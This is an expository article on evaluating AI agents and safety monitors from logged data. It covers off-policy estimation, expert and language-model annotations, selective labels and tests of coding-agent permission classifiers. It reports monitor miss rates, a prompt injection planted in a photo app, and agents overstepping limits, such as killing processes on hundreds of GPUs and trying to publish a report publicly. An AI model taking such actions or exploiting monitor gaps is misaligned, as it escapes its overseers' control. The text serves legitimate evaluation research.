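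For a language model, every action is a piece of text, and two models may give the same command very different probabilities. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on four sets of text-based tasks, including online shopping and household chores. The importance weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The researchers then used several methods to rank agents of different quality. They made most of these agents by replacing a share of an agent's actions, from none to all, with random ones. Importance sampling had an average rank correlation of −0.61 with the true order, and the doubly robust estimator −0.15. Weighted importance sampling reached 0.48, but this overstates its accuracy, because a single logged run dominated the estimate when runs were long, and some of the apparent successes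 came from numbers too small for the computer to represent.

The paper's own method learns a world model from the log and lets the new agent act inside it. This is a form of the direct method, so it depends on the world model's accuracy. Its average correlation was 0.82, but the paper evaluates only the ranking, not the predicted success rates. Most of the rankings involved just five versions of one agent, and telling an agent from a half-random copy of itself is probably easier than choosing between two competent agents.

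If people have already labelled an older model's answers, a developer can evaluate a new model without using text probabilities, which companies often don't disclose. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) matches the old model's labelled answers to the new model's unlabelled ones by meaning, then uses the human labels to correct an automatic scorer, much as the doubly robust estimator corrects its model. This presumably works only if the old model's answers are similar enough to the new one's.

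### Actions missing from the log

Every method so far relies on *coverage*, meaning that the log includes the actions the new policy would take. Suppose the old agent had chosen A all 100 times and succeeded in 80. Importance sampling would give each A a weight of 0.1 and produce an estimate of 0.08, as if B always failed. The direct method's estimate would depend on its model's assumption about B, and the doubly robust estimator would have no real Bs with which to correct that assumption. The true value could be anything from 0.08 to 0.98, and no formula can narrow that range without further assumptions. The same kind of bound applies to commands that a monitor has blocked.

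The effective sample size doesn't reveal this problem, because the weights are all equal and it comes out at 100, the maximum. The average weight is a better check. It should be close to 1 when coverage is complete, and here it is only 0.1. But it can still miss a gap that affects only rare situations. If the old agent undid many ordinary changes but never a database change, a policy that undoes database changes could look safe.

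### Asking experts about the other action

Experts can fill gaps in the log by guessing how an untaken action would have turned out. Researchers call such a guess a *counterfactual annotation*. For example, a doctor might estimate what a patient's potassium level would have been after a double dose.

Adding guesses about untaken actions to the log as extra records can make an estimate wrong even when every guess is right. Tang and Wiens (2023) give an example in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*. Two situations are equally common, and every action earns a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so any policy's average reward is 0.5. The log has one record of each situation. An expert correctly guesses that the untaken action in the first situation would also have earned 1. Adding that guess as a third record makes the first situation seem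 twice as common as the second, and the estimate rises to 2/3.

Their method avoids this by keeping the total weight of each logged case at one:

1. For each case, divide a weight of 1 between the real outcome and the guesses about the other actions. An action without a guess gets no weight.
2. Calculate b⁺(a | x), the average share of weight that goes to information about action a in situation x, whether that information is an outcome or a guess.
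3. For each case, add up w · π(a | x) / b⁺(a | x) · c over the actions, where w is the share from step 1 and c is the outcome or guess. Then average over all cases.

If the experts have rated every untaken action and the shares are equal, the weights cancel, and each case contributes π(a)·r for the action taken plus π(a′)·g for every other action a′, where g is the experts' guess for a′. The estimate is unbiased if the guesses are right on average and every action the new policy might take has either an outcome or a guess.

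In a long treatment, a guess has to include everything that follows. The expert must predict the total reward if the untaken action were followed by the *new* policy's decisions, although a doctor would more naturally imagine the usual care. Tang and Wiens tested how much this matters in a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using 50 logs of 1,000 patients each:

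| Method | Typical error | Effective sample size | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-decision importance sampling, no guesses | 0.113 | 77 | 0.60 |
| Correct guesses added as extra records | 0.128 | 207 | 0.09 |
| Tang and Wiens's weighting, correct guesses | 0.013 | 994 | 0.995 |
| The same, with guesses that assume the old policy continues | 0.070 | 994 | 0.96 |
| The same, after a correction based on the log | 0.028 | 994 | 0.98 |

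The effective sample size is 994 whether the guesses are right or wrong, because the calculation treats a guess like an observation. The study can't show whether experts guess accurately, because Tang and Wiens simulated all the annotations. They say they wanted to understand the mathematics before paying for expert time, and that others still need to find out how accurately people can make such guesses.

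In the example of the failed builds, suppose that experts look at the 90 cases where the agent chose A and estimate that B would have worked 70% of the time. B really works 60% of the time. Pooling the guesses with the ten real outcomes gives B a success rate of (6 + 63) / 100 = 0.69, and the estimate for the new version rises from 0.62 to

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.69 ≈ 0.70.

Tang and Wiens's weighting would give the same result if the experts also rated A correctly in the ten B cases. It keeps the mix of situations right but can't remove a bias in the guesses, and here there are 90 guesses and only ten recorded outcomes.

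### Correcting the guesses with real outcomes

Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *CANDOR* that imperfect annotations can make an estimate worse than it would be without them. They looked for a safer way to use annotations in the doubly robust estimator, which can include them in its outcome model, its correction or both.

They recommend using guesses only in the outcome model. For the failed builds, the model gives B a success rate of 0.69, so the estimate starts at 0.70. The correction uses only real outcomes. The model predicts 6.9 successes from ten Bs, but there were 6, which changes the estimate by 9 × (6 − 6.9) / 100 = −0.08 and returns it to 0.62. Mandyam and colleagues prove that this version is unbiased no matter how biased the guesses are, as long as the logging probabilities are known and the log covers the new policy's actions. If guesses enter the correction, their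 bias carries over into the estimate.

Simply adding guesses as extra records works badly in the doubly robust estimator too. In a test with two situations and perfect guesses, the typical error was 0.317, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary estimator without guesses. In simulations of an exercise app and of sepsis treatment, biased guesses reduced accuracy much more than noisy ones, and the recommended version was consistently among the most accurate.

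A biased estimate can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one. In the example, the recommended version still depends on ten real Bs and has a standard error of about 0.14. The pooled estimate is wrong by 0.08 on average but hardly varies, so its typical error is smaller. With 100 logged decisions, pooling does better as long as the experts are wrong about B by less than about 18 percentage points. With 1,000, that limit falls to about 5 points, because the unbiased estimate becomes more precise while the experts' bias stays the same.

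The proof also fails when the log contains no Bs, which is when people most need help. Nothing in the log can then correct the guess of 70%, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.71. If an expert had guessed 20%, the estimate would have been 0.26, and the log would fit both estimates equally well.

### How many guesses to buy

Since expert time is expensive, Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out when another guess is worth having in Mandyam and colleagues' recommended version. Considering one action on its own, the first guess does no harm if

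ε² ≤ (1 − b) · [ (m + 1)·σ²/m − Δ ],

where ε is the bias of the guesses, b is the action's logging probability, m is the number of real outcomes used to fit the model, σ² is the variance of those outcomes and Δ is how much more the guesses vary.

For B, b is 0.1, m is 10 and σ² is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the guesses vary as much as real outcomes do, Δ is zero, and the first guess helps even when the experts are biased by up to 49 percentage points. With a bias of 10 points, every additional guess helps a little. With a bias of 20 points, the best number is three or four, and using all 90 would be worse than using none. Some sources are so noisy that the first few guesses do harm and only a large batch helps.

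A developer therefore needs to know each source's bias before deciding how many guesses to buy from it. In one of the paper's tests, Xiang and colleagues estimated this bias from 20 real outcomes for every action in every situation, plus 20 guesses from each source. A log with that many real outcomes already has decent coverage, so the method seems better suited to supplementing sparse records than to estimating actions that have no recorded outcomes.

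### Language models as annotators

A language model can annotate records much more cheaply than a doctor. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) used five models, all now old, to annotate hospital records of patients who had received potassium or sodium by drip. Each model read a patient's condition before treatment and predicted the laboratory value three hours after a dose the patient had not received. A fixed formula, not the model, then scored how far that value was from the normal range. The predictions are partly checkable, because the models can also predict the result of the dose a patient did receive. Their accuracy at sorting these results into low, normal and high was 0.79 to 0.89 for potassium and 0.74 to 0.81 for sodium, where 1 is perfect.

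The annotations helped most where the log had the least data. When the log contained patients on low doses and the new policy gave high ones, the annotations reduced the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. When the researchers split the patients by sex instead, the old and new policies were almost the same, so there was little error to reduce. Adding more annotations stopped helping after about 700 for potassium and 500 for sodium, by which point the data covered the possible doses almost evenly. Averaging two models' predictions was no better than using the best model's alone.

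The study used the direct method, so no real outcomes corrected the models' mistakes. Its accuracy check covered only doses that doctors had chosen to give. *CANDOR* includes a similar potassium test with annotations from OpenAI's o1. The version that corrects the guesses had the lowest error in that test with 100 annotations. However, the log came from patients with healthy kidneys and the "true" value from patients with kidney disease, so some of the measured error may reflect differences between the patients rather than between the treatment policies.

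Gains were smaller in Xiang and colleagues' education test, built from 6.1 million records of students solving problems online. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted how long a student would take to respond to a different kind of problem. Using the best mix of their predictions reduced the mean squared error by 10.8% compared with no annotations, or about 5.5% in root mean squared error. The reduction in mean squared error was 8.5% when the researchers had to estimate the models' biases from a pilot.

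### Reasons that nobody recorded

The old coding agent chose between A and B at random. People rarely do, and a log made by people usually leaves out some of what they saw. Suppose programmers had made the same 100 decisions after reading the error messages, and had mostly saved B for the builds that looked hard to fix:

| | Small patch (A) | Undo the change (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy builds (72) | 66 of 70 worked | 2 of 2 worked |
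| Hard builds (28) | 6 of 20 worked | 4 of 8 worked |

The totals are still 72 of 90 and 6 of 10, so anyone without the difficulty column gets 0.62 and concludes that using B more often would lower the success rate from 78%. But B did better on both kinds of build. Taking difficulty into account, the estimate for the new policy is about 0.85. (Two easy Bs would be far too few to rely on in practice.)

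Statisticians call an unrecorded factor like this, which influences both the decision and the outcome, a *hidden confounder*. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of undiagnosed heart failure in an emergency department. It can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, and it also makes the patient more likely to die. Neither the weights nor the outcome model can correct for it, because both come from the same incomplete records. The doubly robust estimator fails too, because its proof assumes that x contains everything that affected both the choice and the result.

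An analyst can assume a limit on how strongly the hidden factor sways each decision, then calculate the worst case. Small effects multiply over a run, as the weights do, so if each step's weight could be wrong by 10%, the weight of a ten-step run could be wrong by a factor of 2.6. Namkoong and colleagues therefore concentrate on cases where only one decision is confounded, such as an experienced doctor's first choice before staff follow a standard protocol. In simulations of sepsis and autism care, their bounds for such cases were narrow enough to be useful. In *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, Bruns-Smith (2022) suggests increasing the assumed strength of the hidden factor to see how quickly the worst case deteriorates. That paper's bounds assume that the factor changes independently at every step, although in medicine it usually persists.

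An agent's own choices should be less of a problem, as long as the log contains everything the agent read before it acted. But people choose which model to use. A programmer may keep the strongest model for the hardest work and also judge its answers more strictly, so comparing two models' average ratings can be misleading. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine the usage log with a small experiment that assigns models at random and a simulator that reruns each candidate model on saved requests. They prove that the experiment and the simulator together are enough to recover each model's true value; the log, however large, only makes that estimate more precise.

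## Labelling actions that were stopped before they happened

A judge who releases a defendant before trial finds out within months whether the defendant comes back to court, but a judge who detains the defendant never learns what would have happened after release. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail decisions to explain why this makes predictive models hard to evaluate, because outcomes are known only for the people judges chose to release, who are not a random sample. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve.

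A monitor that blocks an agent's commands leaves the same gap in its records. The last section's methods need a log that covers the actions in question, but these records lack outcomes for the commands that looked worst.

### Learning only from the released cases

Let X be the recorded facts of a case, D = 1 if someone let it go ahead, and Y = 1 if it ended badly. A developer wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the risk for any case with these facts. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that a model trained on observed outcomes instead estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the risk among cases that a person had already judged fit to go ahead.

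Actions that reviewers allow can be much safer than the ones they stop would have been. Reviewers of a coding agent, for example, might allow deletions only after checking that a backup exists. The log would then show that deletions almost never cause harm, and a monitor trained on it would learn to allow them with or without a backup.

If the log records everything the reviewers looked at, a developer can correct for selection by weighting each released case by 1/P(D = 1 | X), the inverse of its probability of release given that information, as in importance sampling. But this fails for kinds of cases that nobody ever releases. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. Similarly, Anthropic's coding monitor is designed never to approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so its own records should contain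 no outcomes for them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the experts' agreement as a label in these cases. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which is possible because every case has one. If the model predicts a probability of release below some small threshold (5% in their experiments), they add the case to the training data, labelled with the outcome the experts predicted.

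They tried this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first call about each of 47,305 children. Workers screened out the calls that looked safe and investigated the rest, so outcomes were missing for the screened-out calls. The added labels made little difference, partly because workers had screened out few calls with near certainty. The researchers then altered the data so that workers correctly screened out many more calls. A model trained only on investigated calls rated many of these harmless calls as risky, and testing it on investigated calls could not reveal the mistake.

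The method assumes that experts who always agree are right, and that they decide by predicting the outcome. The first assumption fails if the experts share a prejudice, and the second fails if they are following a rule. For example, if the law requires every judge to detain members of a certain group, the judges' agreement is no evidence about what any of those people would have done if released. Reviewers who always reject changes to a production database may likewise be following company policy, and it would be wrong to label a rejected change "harmful" if it would have worked.

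Retraining can make the gap worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a small example that can be described in terms of a lender. Nine tenths of applicants belong to group A and one tenth to group B, and all of them would repay. The lender's model is so simple that it can raise its rating of B only by lowering its rating of A. If the model initially rates B even slightly above A, the lender lends only to B, every loan is repaid, and retraining raises B's rating as far above A's as the model's settings allow. If the lender had outcomes for all applicants, retraining would have removed B's advantage. A more flexible model could avoid this problem, but it would still have no data on group A.

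One remedy is to keep the rejected cases in the training data and assume a range for each one's probability of a good outcome. Training then minimises an upper limit on the error over that range. In a simulated lending market, this method did nearly as well as retraining with every outcome known.

### Lenient and strict judges

Courts often assign cases to judges roughly at random, so a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants. The lenient judge's records therefore include outcomes for defendants the strict judge would have detained.

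*The Selective Labels Problem* uses differences in judges' leniency to test an algorithm against human judges, with a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants. A strict judge releases 700 of another 1,000, and 120 of those 700 miss court. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 by risk and hypothetically detains the 200 riskiest. The outcomes of the remaining 700 are all on record because the lenient judge released them. If 85 of them missed court, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The comparison can still mislead if the algorithm would have released some of the 100 people whom even the lenient judge detained.

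Differences in leniency can also help estimate the average risk of all defendants, including those whom no judge released. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) describes a hypothetical "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everybody, so that the misconduct rate among released defendants is close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so the rate is extrapolated from judges who release a large share of defendants. Suppose that judges who release 80% of defendants see misconduct in 20% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 23%. A straight line through these points reaches 26% at full release. Of 1,000 defendants, 260 would then misbehave if all were released, compared with 207 of the 900 released at the 90% rate. The other 53 would come from the remaining 100 defendants, whose risk of 53% is more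 than twice the average.

In New York City, a risk score built with this correction, which also removed a racial disparity, had a mean squared error 12.1% lower than that of a conventional score. That figure also depends on the extrapolation, because nobody observed what the detained defendants would have done if released.

Users of a coding agent are a poor substitute for judges because no one assigns them commands at random. For example, a cautious user may work on a bank's servers while a careless one works on a hobby project. A company could introduce randomness by assigning sessions at random to a slightly stricter or slightly looser monitor, at least for actions whose worst result it can tolerate.

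### How much the missing outcomes could matter

Even without random assignment, a log can give a range for what the harm rate would have been with no blocking. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, the monitor blocks 100, and 9 of the other 900 turn out to be harmful. If none of the blocked actions would have done harm, the rate without blocking is 9/1,000, or 0.9%. If all of them would have, it is 109/1,000, or 10.9%.

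This range is ten percentage points wide because the monitor blocked 10% of the actions. A million records with the same proportions would give the same range. We can tell even less from the log about how good the monitor is. The monitor may have caught 100 of 109 harmful actions (92%) or none of nine.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption or new evidence, such as the results of letting a random sample of blocked actions run. Economists have studied such assumptions since Charles Manski's work around 1990. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) brings many of them into one framework by limiting how far the risk of unselected cases can differ from that of selected cases with the same recorded facts. In the example, 1% of the allowed actions did harm. A developer might assume that the blocked actions were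 between 1 and 30 times as dangerous. Between 1 and 30 of the 100 blocked actions would then have done harm, and the overall rate would be between 1.0% and 3.9%.

Asking how bad the blocked actions would have to be to change a decision is often easier than estimating how bad they would have been. If the company would accept a harm rate of 5%, the monitor is unnecessary as long as no more than 41 of the 100 blocked actions would have done harm. People can debate whether 41 is plausible without agreeing on a best guess. Rambachan and colleagues use this kind of threshold, called a "breakdown" point, to study loan applications to an Australian bank. The bank's credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, and the breakdown point is how different the unfunded applicants would have to be from the funded ones for that gap to disappear.

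Some comparisons don't depend on the missing outcomes. If a second monitor blocks the same 100 actions plus five of the nine harmful ones, and allows everything else, it is better than the first regardless of what the 100 would have done. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, give conditions under which an alternative algorithm is more accurate than the existing one, and no less fair, for every possible set of missing outcomes. They also warn that accuracy measured only on observed outcomes can be overstated where accuracy matters most, which is a problem for regulators who require proof of it.

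### After the safety driver takes over

Bounds describe a whole log, but an engineer who wants to fix a fault needs a label for a particular event. A well-documented method for getting one comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, uses the term "disengagement" for when a trained operator behind the wheel takes control from the car. Nobody sees what the car would have done next, so the company simulated it, as Schwall, Daniel and colleagues describe in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020).

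1. **Continue the car's own drive.** The simulator starts with the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the operator took over. It runs the driving software on the recorded sensor data and calculates where the car would have gone.
2. **Check for overlap.** Engineers compare the simulated path with the recorded paths of other road users. If the car never occupies the same space as anyone else, the event counts as having no contact.
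3. **Let the other person react.** An overlap may be false, because the recorded road users were reacting to the operator's driving. A model of human collision avoidance therefore replaces the recorded path with a braking or swerving response after a realistic delay. Waymo calibrated the models on real collisions and near misses, with separate versions for heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians.
4. **Grade any contact that remains.** The grade depends on what the car hits, the speed and the angle. It runs from S0, where nobody expects an injury, to S3, where injuries may be critical.

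Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing. The recorded car behind drives through it, because its driver had no reason to brake when the recording was made. The third step gives that driver a chance to brake.

The method resembles Pearl's procedure for counterfactual questions. It keeps everything learned from the real event, changes one thing and predicts what follows. It predicts only a few seconds ahead, so errors have little time to compound.

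The engineers used the software version that was in the car at the time. A newer version would probably have produced fewer collisions, but Waymo had improved it by studying these same disengagements, so the result would have been misleading.

The study covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with an operator on board, and 65,000 miles without one up to September 2020. There were 47 contacts:

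| Severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| S0: no injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| S1: possible light injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| S1: an airbag opens in some vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| S2 and S3: severe or life-threatening | 0 | 0 |

Of the 17 contacts that could have injured someone, 13 appear only in simulation. A record of real collisions would have missed them because the operators prevented them. Four of the simulated contacts also point to a specific problem with right turns. In each, another vehicle tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing to turn. The operator took over, but in the simulation the car turned into the other vehicle's path.

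Schwall and colleagues call the simulations informative but not definitive. In one of the worst cases, a car came towards the Waymo vehicle in the wrong lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo vehicle braked to a complete stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph. This result depended on the engineers' assumption, based on the circumstances, that the other driver was too drunk, ill or tired to react. If that driver would have swerved, the correct label is "no contact".

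False escapes, where the simulator shows no contact but there would have been one, are harder to notice than false collisions. The simulator found no contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. Since it did find contact in 27, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements. If it wrongly showed a safe escape in one of every thousand, it missed about 27 contacts, as many as it found. The procedure also checks more for false collisions than for false escapes, because it uses the reaction models only after the simulation shows an overlap.

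Each model also gives a single response to each situation. If a typical driver would have braked in time but one in twenty would have been looking at a phone, the simulator outputs "no contact", but the accurate label is a 5% chance of contact. Schwall and colleagues suggest probabilities as a possible improvement. Even with perfect labels, 6.1 million miles without a severe collision would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one per two million miles.

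### Test sets for permission classifiers

A few seconds of traffic are much easier to simulate than the weeks after a deletion, when the result depends on which colleague looks for which file. Some newer guardrails use a world model to predict a command's effects. The monitors in the two best-known coding agents instead decide whether an action should run, and their developers test them against earlier decisions or invented cases.

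Anthropic's auto mode is a permission classifier, a model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage rechecks them.

OpenAI's equivalent for its Codex agent is Auto-review, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage it can do, and a separate model reviews each request to act outside the sandbox.

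| Test set | Source of the label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 actions from employees' sessions | Ordinary use, apparently presumed harmless | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Anthropic: 52 real actions that went too far | An employee refused the action, or someone flagged it later | 17% missed |
| Anthropic: 1,000 attempts to leak data | Synthetic, harmful by design | 5.7% missed |
| OpenAI: requests from employees' sessions | The user had approved the request | 99.1% approved |
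| OpenAI: overeager actions | Synthetic, harmful by design | 9.7% missed |
| OpenAI: hijacked agents | Synthetic, harmful by design | 0.7% missed |

These labels record what a person decided at the time, what someone concluded afterwards, or what the designer of a test case intended. None of them comes from an observed outcome, because the action was blocked.

The 52 real cases are the most realistic test of overreach, but the sample is so small that the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that somebody noticed, so it leaves out bad commands that an employee approved absent-mindedly and never thought about again. If those cases are subtler than the ones people caught, the classifier probably misses a larger share of them.

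The same 52 dangerous actions also guided the choice to add a second stage. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of them and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut false blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions, but let through five or six more of the dangerous ones. The fall in false blocks is certain enough to plan around, but with so few dangerous actions, the increase in misses is only a rough estimate.

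OpenAI uses synthetic cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions, but a synthetic case can be less dangerous than its designer intended. The 0.7% miss rate in the table covers attacks that run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI also counted destructive deletions and tampering with data, the miss rate rose to 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review let most of these misses through because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed, so some of the "misses" are errors in the labels.

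A developer who tunes a classifier on synthetic cases also needs to test it on cases it has never seen. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo shared one set of attacks, which Anthropic used to strengthen auto mode, and withheld a second. On the withheld set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating this as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted.

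Even a good classifier's blocks make poor labels when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. With Anthropic's error rates, the classifier blocks about 8 of them, along with 40 harmless ones. Labelling every blocked action "harmful" would be wrong five times out of six. If 100 of the 10,000 were dangerous, about two thirds of those labels would be right.

### Grading severity

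A blocked action can still have a severity grade, because much of the possible damage depends on the type of action. Anthropic's grading model used a scale from 0 to 10, on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's whole source code scores 10.

How well the facts support such a grade depends on what else would have had to happen for the action to cause harm. In one internal incident, auto mode stopped an agent that was about to kill processes on roughly two thousand computing units, with deletions queued that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Engineers can determine that result from the list of commands. In another, an agent failed to upload a report and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Whether that would have done harm depends on who would have found the report before someone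 took it down.

Anthropic used the scale to compare sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested (a grade of 7 or more) appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These actions did run, so graders could see what happened. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier. That would create the kind of hidden confounding that distorted the comparison of small patches and undone changes.

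### What an approval proves

The other comparison in Anthropic's August 2026 post was a controlled experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

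The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode stopped 800 that a tester had approved, testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed, and 110 got past both. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is *approval fatigue*, in which people who see a long series of harmless requests stop reading them.

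The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose, so programmers may be more careful with their own projects. The experiment also measured only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. It still has an advantage over most approval data, because the researchers wrote the commands and knew the right answer.

Its results allow a rough calculation of what an approval is worth as a label. Assume that one command in a hundred is dangerous, that people approve 86.4% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, and that they approve 97% of safe ones, which is about how often Claude Code users approve requests overall. The chance that an *approved* command is dangerous is then

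0.01 × 0.864 / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.9%.

Approval lowers the risk that a command is unsafe from 1% to 0.9%, so it is almost no evidence of safety. Refusal raises the risk to about 4.4%, which makes it better evidence of danger, although most refused commands would still be safe. People also refuse commands because they have changed their minds or would rather do the job another way.

In OpenAI's test, Auto-review agreed with users on 99.1% of the requests they had approved. The test counts the other 0.9% as needless friction, but users may have been wrong to approve some of those requests. Training a classifier to match these approvals more closely could make it more convenient but less safe.

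Approval is better evidence about permission. A user who clicks "yes" has authorised that command, even if the result is bad. But an approval may come from a broad rule written months earlier rather than a decision about the command in question. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically allows some shell commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. OpenAI likewise found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command beginning with "python". A log that marks all of these commands "approved" doesn't distinguish such rules from individual decisions. Permission for one command also doesn't extend to the next similar one, and some of auto mode's misses came from assuming that it does.

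A user's approval of a plan is probably more informative than approval of a single command. Users reject plans far more often, which suggests that at least some of them read the plans.

A log can preserve these differences if it records whether a person or a rule approved the action, how many requests the person had already seen, and any reason for a refusal. It should also keep a blocked action separate from whatever the agent did next. In OpenAI's illustration of typical use, Auto-review denies 7 of 10,000 actions. The agent finds a safer way to continue after four of those denials, and stops to ask the user after the other three. If the safer way works, the log should record that as the outcome of the new action and leave the blocked action's outcome blank.

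## Predicting the consequences of an agent's next action

A permission classifier such as auto mode decides whether to allow a command without predicting what the command would do. Other guardrails first predict the result and then judge that prediction. They aim to stop actions that look harmless but cause trouble later.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent setting up a Python project. The easiest way to get the code running was to change the computer's main Python installation. The project would then work, but other services that depended on the old version would break, and repairing them could mean reinstalling the system. A guardrail that checks only the current screen would probably allow the change, because it solves the immediate problem.

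### From emulated tools to simulated computers

These guardrails developed from ToolEmu, a 2023 test environment in which a language model simulates an agent's tools. If the agent orders a bank transfer, the model writes what the bank's software might return, and no money moves. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports 934 runs on ToolEmu's test cases. A model-based evaluator judged that 524 of them contained a risky action. When asked in general terms whether such actions are dangerous, the agents answered correctly more than 98% of the time. But they often failed to recognise the same dangers in a run, or went ahead anyway. This is a reason to ask about consequences separately before each action.

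In *SafeMCP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) present a guardrail that predicts the state after each tool call. It blocks the call if that state is unsafe, and otherwise removes any tools that could then cause serious harm. They built its training data partly with ToolEmu's tools and also used ToolEmu as one of their tests, so the ToolEmu result may not carry over to real software.

Newer simulators learn from real computers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, presents a language model trained on more than 10 million recorded trajectories from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web browsers and phones. Given the history and the next action, it writes what the computer would display. Factual accuracy was its weakest quality throughout the last stage of training, perhaps because the model often has to supply the contents of files and web pages it has never seen.

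A guardrail can predict the next screen perfectly and still miss the harm an action causes. When someone deletes a branch on a server, the terminal prints the branch's name and the word "deleted", whether or not the branch held the only copy of a colleague's work. The guardrail also needs to predict how the new state will affect the people who depend on it.

### One action through the guardrail

SafePred handles each action in five steps:

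1. **Receive a proposal.** The agent proposes an action. The guardrail also gets the task, the agent's plan, a text description of the screen and up to seven earlier steps.
2. **Predict the next state.** A language model describes what will change on the screen.
3. **Predict later effects.** The same model writes whether the action advances the task, creates an obstacle or does something irreversible.
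4. **Compare both predictions with written rules.** The model lists the rules the action would break and explains why. The guardrail converts the list into a risk score.
5. **Allow the action or ask for a revision.** If the score is at or below a threshold, the action runs. Otherwise the agent receives the explanation and some advice, revises its plan and proposes something else, which goes through the same check.

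In one test, a script prompted an agent for the administrator's password, and the agent was about to type a made-up one, "password". The guardrail predicted that the password could be exposed in logs or scripts. After the warning, the agent stopped and waited for the user to type the real one.

The third step summarises the future instead of simulating it action by action, which avoids some compounding error. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *R-WoM* that three models, all now old, chose the correct next screen from two options 77% to 86% of the time. When the models wrote out whole procedures, only 50% to 65% matched the documented ones. Giving the models relevant tutorials raised this to 85% to 95%.

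In *SeerGuard*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) designed a system for phones that first screens the user's request. Before each tap, it describes the screen that would follow, labels the action safe or unsafe, and gives a reason. If the label is "unsafe", the task ends and the agent cannot revise the action. In one case, a photo app contained a planted instruction to buy 100 NVIDIA shares, and SeerGuard stopped the agent before it opened the trading app.

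SafePred's best results came from large general models given only a prompt. Chen and colleagues also trained a small version, SafePred-8B, on 1,575 predictions by three larger models. SeerGuard's predictor learned from 148,000 examples, including questions about the next screen, general safety texts, phone recordings labelled by a larger model, a few risky operations the researchers collected by hand, and invented phone tasks.

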